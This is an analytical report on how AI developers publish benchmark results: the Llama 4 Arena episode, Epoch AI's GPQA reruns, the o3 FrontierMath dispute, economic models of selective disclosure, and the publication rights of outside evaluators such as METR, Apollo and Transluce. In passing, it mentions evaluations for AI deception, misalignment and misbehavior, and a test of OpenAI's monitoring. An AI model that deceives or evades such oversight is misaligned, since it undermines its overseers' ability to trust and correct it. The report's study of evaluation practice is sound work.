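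A better version of a model also helps the public only if the developer releases it. In April 2025, the Llama 4 Maverick entry on Arena's leaderboard was an experimental model that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said he had barely been involved in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

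Arena has since changed its rules several times. Under its May 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025), a developer that tested more than ten versions in parallel received a "provisional" score until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 earlier ones would cut luck's expected boost to the best of 27 versions from 13 points to about 8. The April 2026 rules (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026) extend the label to every model that a developer tested anonymously before release, but require only "enough" fresh votes. Under these rules, developers may also list a model shortly before its public release if they confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

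Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three per developer at a time. A later version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither change. Developers may still test several versions and withdraw them, and Arena still gives the results only to the developer. Arena did accept another of their recommendations, a public list of the models it retires.

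### Epoch AI's reruns of GPQA Diamond

The evidence on accuracy is more reassuring. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the strongest model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap in points | Epoch's standard error |
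|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

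None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by taking a majority vote over many attempts.

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven developers that reported their own scores, six reported higher scores than Epoch did. Across all seven, the developers' scores averaged 1.1 points above Epoch's. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight. Developers may therefore tend to overstate their scores slightly, but the evidence for this is weak.

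Epoch's test would also have missed a moderate overstatement of any single model's score. Epoch counts a gap as significant only if it is at least about twice the standard error, so to be detected, Grok 4's score would have had to be 4 points too high, and Claude Opus 4.1's more than 6. If developers published their models' answers, a question-by-question comparison could detect much smaller gaps, as in ISED's example of two rival models.

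The comparison makes large score inflation on this benchmark unlikely, at least for these models. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score was within Epoch's margin of error, even though its Arena score in the same month belonged to a different version. But GPQA Diamond is one of the easier benchmarks to reproduce. The model answers multiple-choice questions without tools, so two testers' methods can differ in fewer ways than on a coding benchmark, where the harness alone can change a score by more than ten points.

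### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known case of a rerun failing to match a reported score involves FrontierMath, a math benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems were new and unpublished, so they could not have been in the models' training data, and the leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

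On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the livestream that the company had achieved this internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing on each problem. Most people remembered the 25%, but according to an article on BusinessGhana, OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched what Epoch later measured.

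At about the same time, Epoch announced that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. It did not explain what OpenAI had received in return until January 2025, by which time Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

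The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. It was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but it did not do so systematically, and many did not know.

OpenAI's access to the problems made the 25% score harder to interpret. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either statement. A developer can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by using it to decide which experimental model to continue with, and rival developers did not have that option.

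OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. On April 18, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports, Epoch published its own results, which put o3 at around 10%. Several things had changed since December:

| Condition | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A pre-release version of o3 | The public version, which OpenAI had optimised for speed, cost and everyday use |
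| Computing | "Aggressive" settings | Probably much less |
| Harness | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch's |
| Problems | Probably 180, from the November 2024 edition | 290, from the February 2025 edition |

ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, gave some independent support for the first two differences. According to BusinessGhana, it said the public o3 was a different model and every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Epoch listed the harness, the computing power and the problem set as possible explanations but didn't decide among them.

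The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI's December version scored 25% on 180 problems, so it solved about 45. Epoch later made ten of the 300 problems public and kept 290 private, according to its dataset notes as reproduced by Our World in Data. If the private set left out at most ten of the original 180, the December version would have solved at least 35 of the 290, or 12%, even if it had failed every problem that Epoch added. That is close to Epoch's 10%, but a model that solves a quarter of one batch is unlikely to fail every problem in the next. The different model and the extra computing probably account for much of the gap.

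The gap is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI trained on the problems. If it had, the public o3 would probably have benefited too, unless OpenAI built it from an earlier version. A score of 10% doesn't look like the result of memorised solutions, but OpenAI could still have benefited in subtler ways from having the problems during development.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It meant to use the 50 problems with withheld solutions to test OpenAI's models against answers that no developer had. Epoch now states in its dataset notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has also become more explicit about who ran a test. When it later pooled many FrontierMath runs to count the problems that at least one model had solved,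 it noted that OpenAI had conducted the 16 ChatGPT Agent runs and that Epoch had graded them.

### Whether accuracy or selection is the larger problem

Selective reporting looks like a larger problem than inaccurate scores. When Epoch repeated a simple test, developers' own scores were only about a point higher on average than Epoch's. The two prominent failures came mostly from the companies' choices of what to show, and neither required a false number. OpenAI led with a result from an expensive setting and a version of o3 that customers never received, and Meta entered a version of Maverick that it had tuned for Arena's voters.

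Outsiders know much less about how much selection distorts the overall picture. On Arena, luck alone probably adds 10 to 20 points at first to the top score among many versions, and less as votes accumulate. For launch tables, outsiders can't estimate the distortion even roughly, because they don't know which other benchmarks the developer ran or how its model scored on them. The evidence that reported scores are accurate also comes largely from eight models and one multiple-choice exam. Similar reruns of coding and agent benchmarks, where testers have many more conditions to match, could well show larger gaps between reported and rerun scores.

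## Why do developers publish selectively if silence looks suspicious?

Selective reporting would mostly stop if every reader who noticed a benchmark missing from a launch post assumed that the model did badly on it. Omitting a mediocre score would then hurt a developer more than publishing it. Economists made this argument about sellers of ordinary goods in 1981 and have since found several reasons why it fails. These reasons call for different remedies. For example, a public list of the tests a developer ran helps with some of them but does little about others.

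### The argument that silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. Buyers therefore take "at least six" on a label to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples could have charged more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty.

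The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose many developers each have a result between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each wants readers to think as highly of its model as possible. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides on company disclosure, goes through the argument step by step. At first, readers assume a silent developer has the average result, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then gains by publishing, so only those below 0.5 stay silent. Readers realise this and lower their estimate to 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too. More developers publish and the estimate keeps halving, in a process economists call unravelling, until only a developer with a result of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

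Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who knows many facts about a product. Milgrom also pointed out that the argument assumes buyers can check both each fact and the salesman's claim to have reported everything. Epoch AI's reruns suggest that developers rarely publish false scores, at least on simple tests, but outsiders usually can't check whether a developer has published all its results. The argument also assumes that publishing is free, and that readers pay attention and agree on which results are bad.

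### Readers don't know which tests a developer ran

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Dye's explanation was that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose.

In the AI version, a developer has a result with probability *q*. A developer without one has no way to prove it. Developers with a result publish if it is above some threshold *t*. The silent group then consists of developers with no result (a share 1 − *q* of all developers, with average quality 0.5) and developers hiding a result below *t* (a share *qt*, with average quality *t*/2). A developer whose result is exactly *t* must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* has to equal the average quality of the silent group:

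$$t = \frac{(1-q)\times\frac{1}{2} + qt\times\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + qt}$$

The solution is

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{1-q}}{1+\sqrt{1-q}}$$

| Chance that a developer has a result (*q*) | Threshold for publishing (*t*) | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | None stay silent, except at a result of 0 |

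When *q* is 0.5, developers hide 41% of the results they have. Developers with poor results benefit from staying silent because readers can't tell them apart from the 71% of silent developers who have nothing to publish.

A public list of the tests each developer ran would remove doubt about whether a test took place. For any test on the list, *q* is 1 and the developer gains nothing by hiding the result. But the list has to be nearly complete, because even slight doubt that a test took place helps a developer hide a poor result. Raising *q* from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold by 0.15, almost as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

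For AI, *q* varies greatly between benchmarks. Readers can be fairly sure that a large developer has run a test that all its rivals report, so Chan's question about the benchmarks missing from the GPT-4o post was reasonable. But most benchmarks in the 2025 launch announcements appeared in only one developer's releases, so leaving one out looks normal. Outsiders may not even know that an internal test exists.

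Timing also affects disclosure. Jiang notes that companies are more likely to disclose bad news as an earnings announcement approaches, because investors become surer that managers already know the figures. A model's public release similarly gives developers more reason to disclose standard benchmark scores. Once anyone can run the model, an outside tester may publish a missing score within days, so the developer gains little by hiding it. Even a few days' delay can still help the developer, since many people compare models on launch day.

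A developer that designs its own test can also choose how much the test will reveal. In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, Shishkin (2023) studied someone who designs a test and can later pretend that it produced no evidence. If the test often produces none, the designer does best with a pass/fail test, which shows only whether quality is above a threshold. A developer could therefore have a strategic reason to prefer a pass/fail result to a score, even before it knows how its model will do.

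### Publishing has a cost

*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) reviews another explanation, which Verrecchia proposed in 1983. Suppose everyone knows that every developer has a result, but publishing it costs the developer an amount *c*. A developer whose result is exactly at the threshold for publishing, *t*, does equally well either way. Publishing leaves it with *t* − *c*, and staying silent gives it the average quality of the silent developers, *t*/2. The threshold is therefore 2*c*, as *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* (Smith) also shows. If *c* is 0.1, developers with results below 0.2 stay silent and readers value them at 0.1. A developer with a result of 0.15 knows that readers underestimate it, but publishing would leave it with only 0.05. If *c* is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

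A list of tests can't solve this problem. With *q* at 0.9, a publishing cost of 0.1 raises Dye's threshold from 0.24 to 0.35. A complete list would lower it only to 0.20, so developers would still withhold results below that. To get those results published, someone would have to lower the cost of publishing or increase the penalty for silence.

For AI developers, much of the harm from disclosure comes from rivals. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages competitors from good news that encourages them. A high score may persuade a rival that it is too far behind to compete for some customers, so the developer has good reason to publish it. A description of the harness or training method behind the score could help the rival catch up. This may partly explain why developers often publish a score prominently and say little about how they got it.

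### Why launch-day impressions matter so much

The economic models assume that a company cares about what people think of it today. Verrecchia calls this the most difficult problem with the early work, because shareholders might prefer managers to think about future profits and avoid disclosures that would reduce them. One answer is that current valuation matters a great deal to a company that is about to raise money. This fits AI developers well, since they need large amounts of capital for computing. Customers' current opinions matter too, because a business that builds its software around one model may be slow to switch.

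Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that developers' interest in favourable results gives them strong incentives to game audits and influence how evaluators report them. But companies can also have reasons to disclose bad news. Smith notes that managers release bad forecasts more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. An AI developer that launches several models a year also has some reason to protect its credibility for the next launch, though that reason is weak if outsiders never learn what it left out.

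### More benchmarks than readers can follow

Even a developer with nothing to hide can't put 200 results in a launch post and expect people to read them. Milgrom considered a salesman whose buyer can take in only *k* of *N* facts. The salesman can report the *k* most favourable, and a sensible buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported.

To see what this means for a launch table, suppose that a developer publishes ten results. Each gives the model's rank among comparable models, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ten results average 0.74, and the lowest is 0.52. If the hidden results are spread evenly between 0 and 0.52, they average 0.26, and the model's overall average depends on how many there are:

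| Tests the developer ran | Results hidden | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.38 |

The same ten published results could come from a strong model, an average one or a fairly weak one. Knowing how many tests the developer ran would help a reader tell these cases apart, even with the other scores hidden. The reader's estimate of the model would be rough, and it would be too low if the developer left out benchmarks because they were old, redundant or irrelevant to the product.

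Many readers won't make any such correction, because they see only the headline number. Suppose that publishing is free and every developer is known to have a result, but a share *n* of readers ignores silence and assumes that a silent developer is average. If the developer cares about the average opinion of all readers, the threshold satisfies

$$t = n \times \frac{1}{2} + (1-n) \times \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{n}{1+n}$$

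If half of readers ignore silence, developers with results below 0.33 stay quiet, and if only a fifth do, the threshold drops to 0.17. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds a similar pattern in a different model, where the threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to be informed.

Readers who look only at the headline won't see a list of tests in an appendix, but they might notice a blank next to a developer's name on a leaderboard, because it appears alongside the scores.

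### Audiences that want different results

Unravelling also requires readers to agree on which result is worst. Everyone prefers more apples, but people disagree about whether an AI model should be better at finding software vulnerabilities. A high score may attract security companies and investors but worry governments. If the developer publishes no score, a customer may suspect that the model is weak and a regulator that it is dangerous. The developer may prefer this ambiguity to publishing a score that would upset one of them.

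A company is sometimes more believable when its statements reach different audiences at once. Verrecchia's survey cites several studies of companies whose unverifiable statements reach two audiences, such as investors and competitors. A company that exaggerates to impress investors may also attract competitors, so both audiences have more reason to believe what it says. Similarly, a developer that exaggerates its model's hacking ability to impress investors risks closer attention from regulators. This risk is some reason to trust what the developer says about dangerous abilities, but it doesn't oblige the developer to say anything.

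### Good reasons to withhold

Some omissions are justified. ISED thinks evaluators should be as open as possible by default but may need to withhold three kinds of material. The first is test questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, which may contain dangerous instructions. The second is detailed accounts of how testers got around a model's safeguards, which would help others do the same. The third is test questions that developers could train on if they were published. Keeping only a small sample secret may not be enough, since developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones.

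These reasons mostly justify withholding questions and methods, not scores. ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and validated a sensitive dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and share the details only with trusted bodies such as government institutes. Withholding scores is sometimes justified too, because a criminal could use a precise score on a test of attack skills to choose a model. A breakdown by type of attack would help them even more.

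Commercial secrecy is also a legitimate concern. A developer that explains a new training method to support a score may give away months of work. Staufer and colleagues recommend redaction as a simple and well-established way to protect sensitive information. Smith cites research showing that companies frequently redact contracts they must file with the American securities regulator. But outsiders can't see whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result.

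Limited staff time is a more ordinary reason. If infrastructure problems spoil three of ten planned trials shortly before a launch, the team may reasonably report the other seven instead of delaying the release. Writing up 200 benchmarks properly would also take many more hours than writing up a selection. But a developer without time for a full write-up can still list what it ran, or add the missing details a few weeks later.

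These reasons don't explain every gap. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025, on how thoroughly they covered various topics. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it. They averaged only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes how the evaluators were selected and paid. Stating who paid for an evaluation takes one sentence and wouldn't help anyone plan a biological attack. Some of these omissions may be habit, since few readers had asked for the information.

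### Could a duty to publish discourage testing?

If developers had to publish every result, they might run fewer tests. A 1985 paper by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, cited in Verrecchia's survey, examines how a duty to report affects a company's incentive to gather information.

Dye's model shows why this is a reasonable worry. Take a developer that doesn't yet know how good its model is. If it can hide a bad result, a test can only help it: a result above *t* raises readers' opinion from *t* to the true value, and a result below *t* stays secret. The average gain from running the test is

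$$\int_t^1 (v-t)\,dv = \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}$$

where *v* is the result. This comes to 0.17 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.29 when *q* is 0.9. Under a duty to publish, good and bad results cancel out. The developer can expect a valuation of 0.5 on average if it tests, and also 0.5 if it doesn't, provided that readers believe it has no result. Even a cheap test is then not worth running for publicity alone.

Developers need measurements to guide training and to decide whether a model is ready for release, so a duty to publish probably wouldn't stop them from running most routine benchmarks. It is more likely to discourage tests that mainly serve outsiders, such as an expensive search for dangerous abilities that the company would rather not find. A rule could also require developers to run certain tests, but they could still put little effort into them, and a half-hearted search for dangerous abilities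 tends to produce a reassuring result.

### Would one company's openness put pressure on the rest?

Some supporters of independent testing hope that if one company lets outsiders test its models and publish the results, people will ask why its rivals refuse, and the rivals will follow. Dye's model gives this idea some support. If the first company's example convinces readers that its rivals probably have similar results, and *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, rivals with results between 0.24 and 0.41 will start to publish. The worst performers, with results below 0.24, will still withhold them.

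Companies in other industries have followed a competitor's disclosure with their own. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks followed Citibank after it reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries, and how waste management firms followed Chambers Development after it took a write-off. But both leaders had disclosed bad news, which gave investors reason to think worse of similar companies that stayed silent. The first AI developer to accept full independent testing will probably be one that expects to do well. Good results could even make it easier for rivals to stay silent, if readers take them as a sign that AI models in general are better than expected.

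Whether one company's openness encourages its rivals to publish can also depend on why they are silent. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied several parties with information for the same audience. They found that, under some conditions, disclosure by one party encourages the others if concealing information is costly, but discourages them if disclosing it is costly. If AI developers stay silent mainly because publishing takes staff time and helps competitors, one company's openness could therefore lead others to publish less. Smith adds that in the cost model, publishing doesn't raise companies' valuations on average, so its costs are a loss to them. Each would be better off if it could commit in advance never to publish, which suggests that developers may not be eager to build a system of full disclosure together.

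It can also be hard to tell whether a developer has refused testing. For example, the developers that promised the British government's institute early access to their models didn't appear to be refusing, even when the institute had trouble getting it. A company can also accept a narrower test, or choose an evaluator that demands less, and truthfully say that outsiders have tested its model.

Supporters of independent testing sometimes point to Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers cooperate partly because good ratings sell cars. But Euro NCAP can also buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's help, so refusing to cooperate does little to prevent a bad rating. Epoch AI can similarly test released models without special permission. But outsiders need the developer's consent to test unreleased models or see the results of private internal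 tests. In those cases, a large customer or government that demands the results before signing a contract probably puts more pressure on the developer than public embarrassment does.

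## What may outside evaluators publish, and who can stop them?

An evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model, or read a developer's internal results, needs the developer's permission. The developer can attach conditions, which usually cover what the evaluator may publish. How much the public learns depends mainly on five terms: who approves the text, what the company may redact, whether the evaluator may tell readers about redactions, whether the company can withdraw, and who pays. Since 2023 some evaluators have won the right to publish without approval and to disclose redactions, but companies still have wide powers to remove evidence.

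### Reports that needed the company's approval

In its earliest work with developers, METR had no right to publish its findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement, and asks people not to call them audits.

By 2025 evaluators could publish if the company agreed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, which required them to submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI said it checked submissions for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its definition of confidential information covered the evaluator's own work, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, so the contracts, read literally, required evaluators to get permission even to disclose those terms.

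The definition also covered any "versions and snapshots" of a model that OpenAI had not released by the time the evaluator wanted to publish. Evaluators often test an early snapshot, and the developer may then release a later one, so results from the early snapshot could remain confidential after the launch. Another excerpt ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but a developer may launch several newer models in that time.

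In practice, OpenAI seems to have removed little from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a LessWrong comment:

- details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1

Sato added that none of these affected METR's conclusions.

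Anthropic had similar powers over a review that METR published on October 20, 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small changes to the wording and methods in response to the company's comments, but kept all its conclusions.

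These two cases suggest that companies use their approval rights sparingly. But published reports are a biased sample, because reports that companies veto never appear. Evaluators that know they will need approval may also write more cautiously from the start, which wouldn't show up in a list of redactions.

### METR's pilot with four developers

For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve or block the text.

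Each company could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without readers being told, so readers must rely on METR's judgement of whether those details mattered.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the pilot silently. This let companies read METR's private reports on them before deciding whether to stay. If a fifth company had started the pilot and left, the public might never have known.

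Silent exits can make published assessments look better than assessments in general. Suppose that 20% of assessments find something damaging, and that half of the companies concerned leave. Out of 100 assessments, 10 would vanish. Of the 90 that remained, 10 would contain a damaging finding, or about 11%. In general, if a share *b* of assessments is damaging and a share *e* of the companies with damaging findings leaves, the share that readers see is

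$$\frac{b(1-e)}{1-be}$$

Naming the companies at the start would remove much of this problem, because people would ask what had happened to a missing report.

METR also acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with companies had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions during it. It said it had a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

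Leaving out weak claims is good practice if an evaluator applies the same standard to flattering and unflattering ones. The only omissions METR mentioned were unflattering claims, so leaving them out may have made the report slightly more favorable to the companies. Readers probably lost more from the lack of comparisons, because one evaluator had access to four developers' best internal models in the same month, a rare chance to compare them under similar conditions.

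In a February 2026 account of its confidentiality policy, METR also said that when staff comment on developers outside its reports, they should rely only on public information. They may say that one developer's model did better than another's on METR's tests, but outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer is close to being able to do a certain task. METR lists forecasting on public prediction markets as an easy way to leak inside knowledge, so some of the people who know most about unreleased models can't openly correct a public forecast they know is wrong.

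### Anthropic's three levels of access

METR published new principles for its risk assessments on October 14, 2026, and cited them in its November assessment of Anthropic. There, METR explained that it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

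The day after METR published its principles, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and reasoning.

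The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff members have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. The rest of METR is walled off from the team's work.

Anthropic divides its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, it chooses what to share for a narrow study, and evaluators need its approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove information in specified categories, but they may publish their opinion on whether the removal was justified. METR is at the top level, which has the same publication rights as the middle level but much deeper access.

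Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information belongs to one of the categories, so METR can tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction but can't publish the redacted information. In the heavily redacted November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, rather than only information in a short list of categories. This may be because the work began under an earlier agreement.

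Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights. In July 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a trial review of the chemical and biological sections of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider access once it finishes reviewing a later report.

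Accenture, a consulting company, differs from METR mainly in its funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it would be assessing a company whose product it relies on.

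### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators access similar to employees'. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

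Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

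The rules for conversations with OpenAI's employees are stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from a careless remark, but makes it hard to use an employee's account of a problem that left no written record. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance.

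Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce controls the text it publishes, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also test at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and the agreement bars it from publishing results about such models.

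The ban matters for anyone tracking AI progress, because a developer's strongest models may be internal. Anthropic's terms were looser on this point and let METR publish results for unreleased Anthropic models under anonymous labels. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings, so an unfavorable result on an internal model would at least reach people with some authority over the company.

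METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. The two have also reached a preliminary agreement on a test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will by contrast share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

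The four arrangements below show how far the terms have changed.

| Term | OpenAI's contracts as of 2025 | METR's pilot, early 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text? | OpenAI | METR | METR | Transluce |
| What can the company remove? | Anything confidential, including results from unreleased models | Any non-public information about itself | Information in specified categories, as judged by Anthropic | Non-public information; the agreement also bars all results on internal-only models |
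| Can readers learn of redactions? | Yes, in the case of GPT-5 | Only those that METR considered highly relevant | Yes, and METR can dispute them | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |
| Can the company withdraw? | It can refuse to approve publication | Yes, silently, until it approves the use of its information | Probably, but not silently | Probably, but not silently |
| Who pays the evaluator? | OpenAI offers payment, which some decline | METR's donors | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | Not OpenAI, though it covers computing, equipment and workspace |

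The withdrawal entries in the last two columns are inferences. In both cases the company and the evaluator announced the work in advance, so people would notice if no report appeared.

Critics focused more on access than on publication. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Narrow access also limits what evaluators can publish, because they can't report problems they had no chance to see.

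### What developers promise, and what they could promise

Outside evaluators' rights to publish come from individual contracts, and developers' public policies don't guarantee them. In December 2025, researchers scored 12 developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. None of the developers committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without suppression. METR's pilot a few months later showed that a company may agree to more in a contract than it promises in its framework. But a company that gives up its veto over publication in one contract can ask for it back in the next without breaking any public commitment.

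*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes more durable terms, under which evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction was material to the conclusions. A company that refused a request for information would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

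The agreements of late 2026 already include some of this, especially the evaluator's right to say when redactions matter. But they allow too much to be redacted, since "non-public information" covers nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company. Most are also short pilots. A company that dislikes the results of a pilot can decline to arrange another, whereas outsiders would notice if it ended a continuous assessment that produced quarterly reports.

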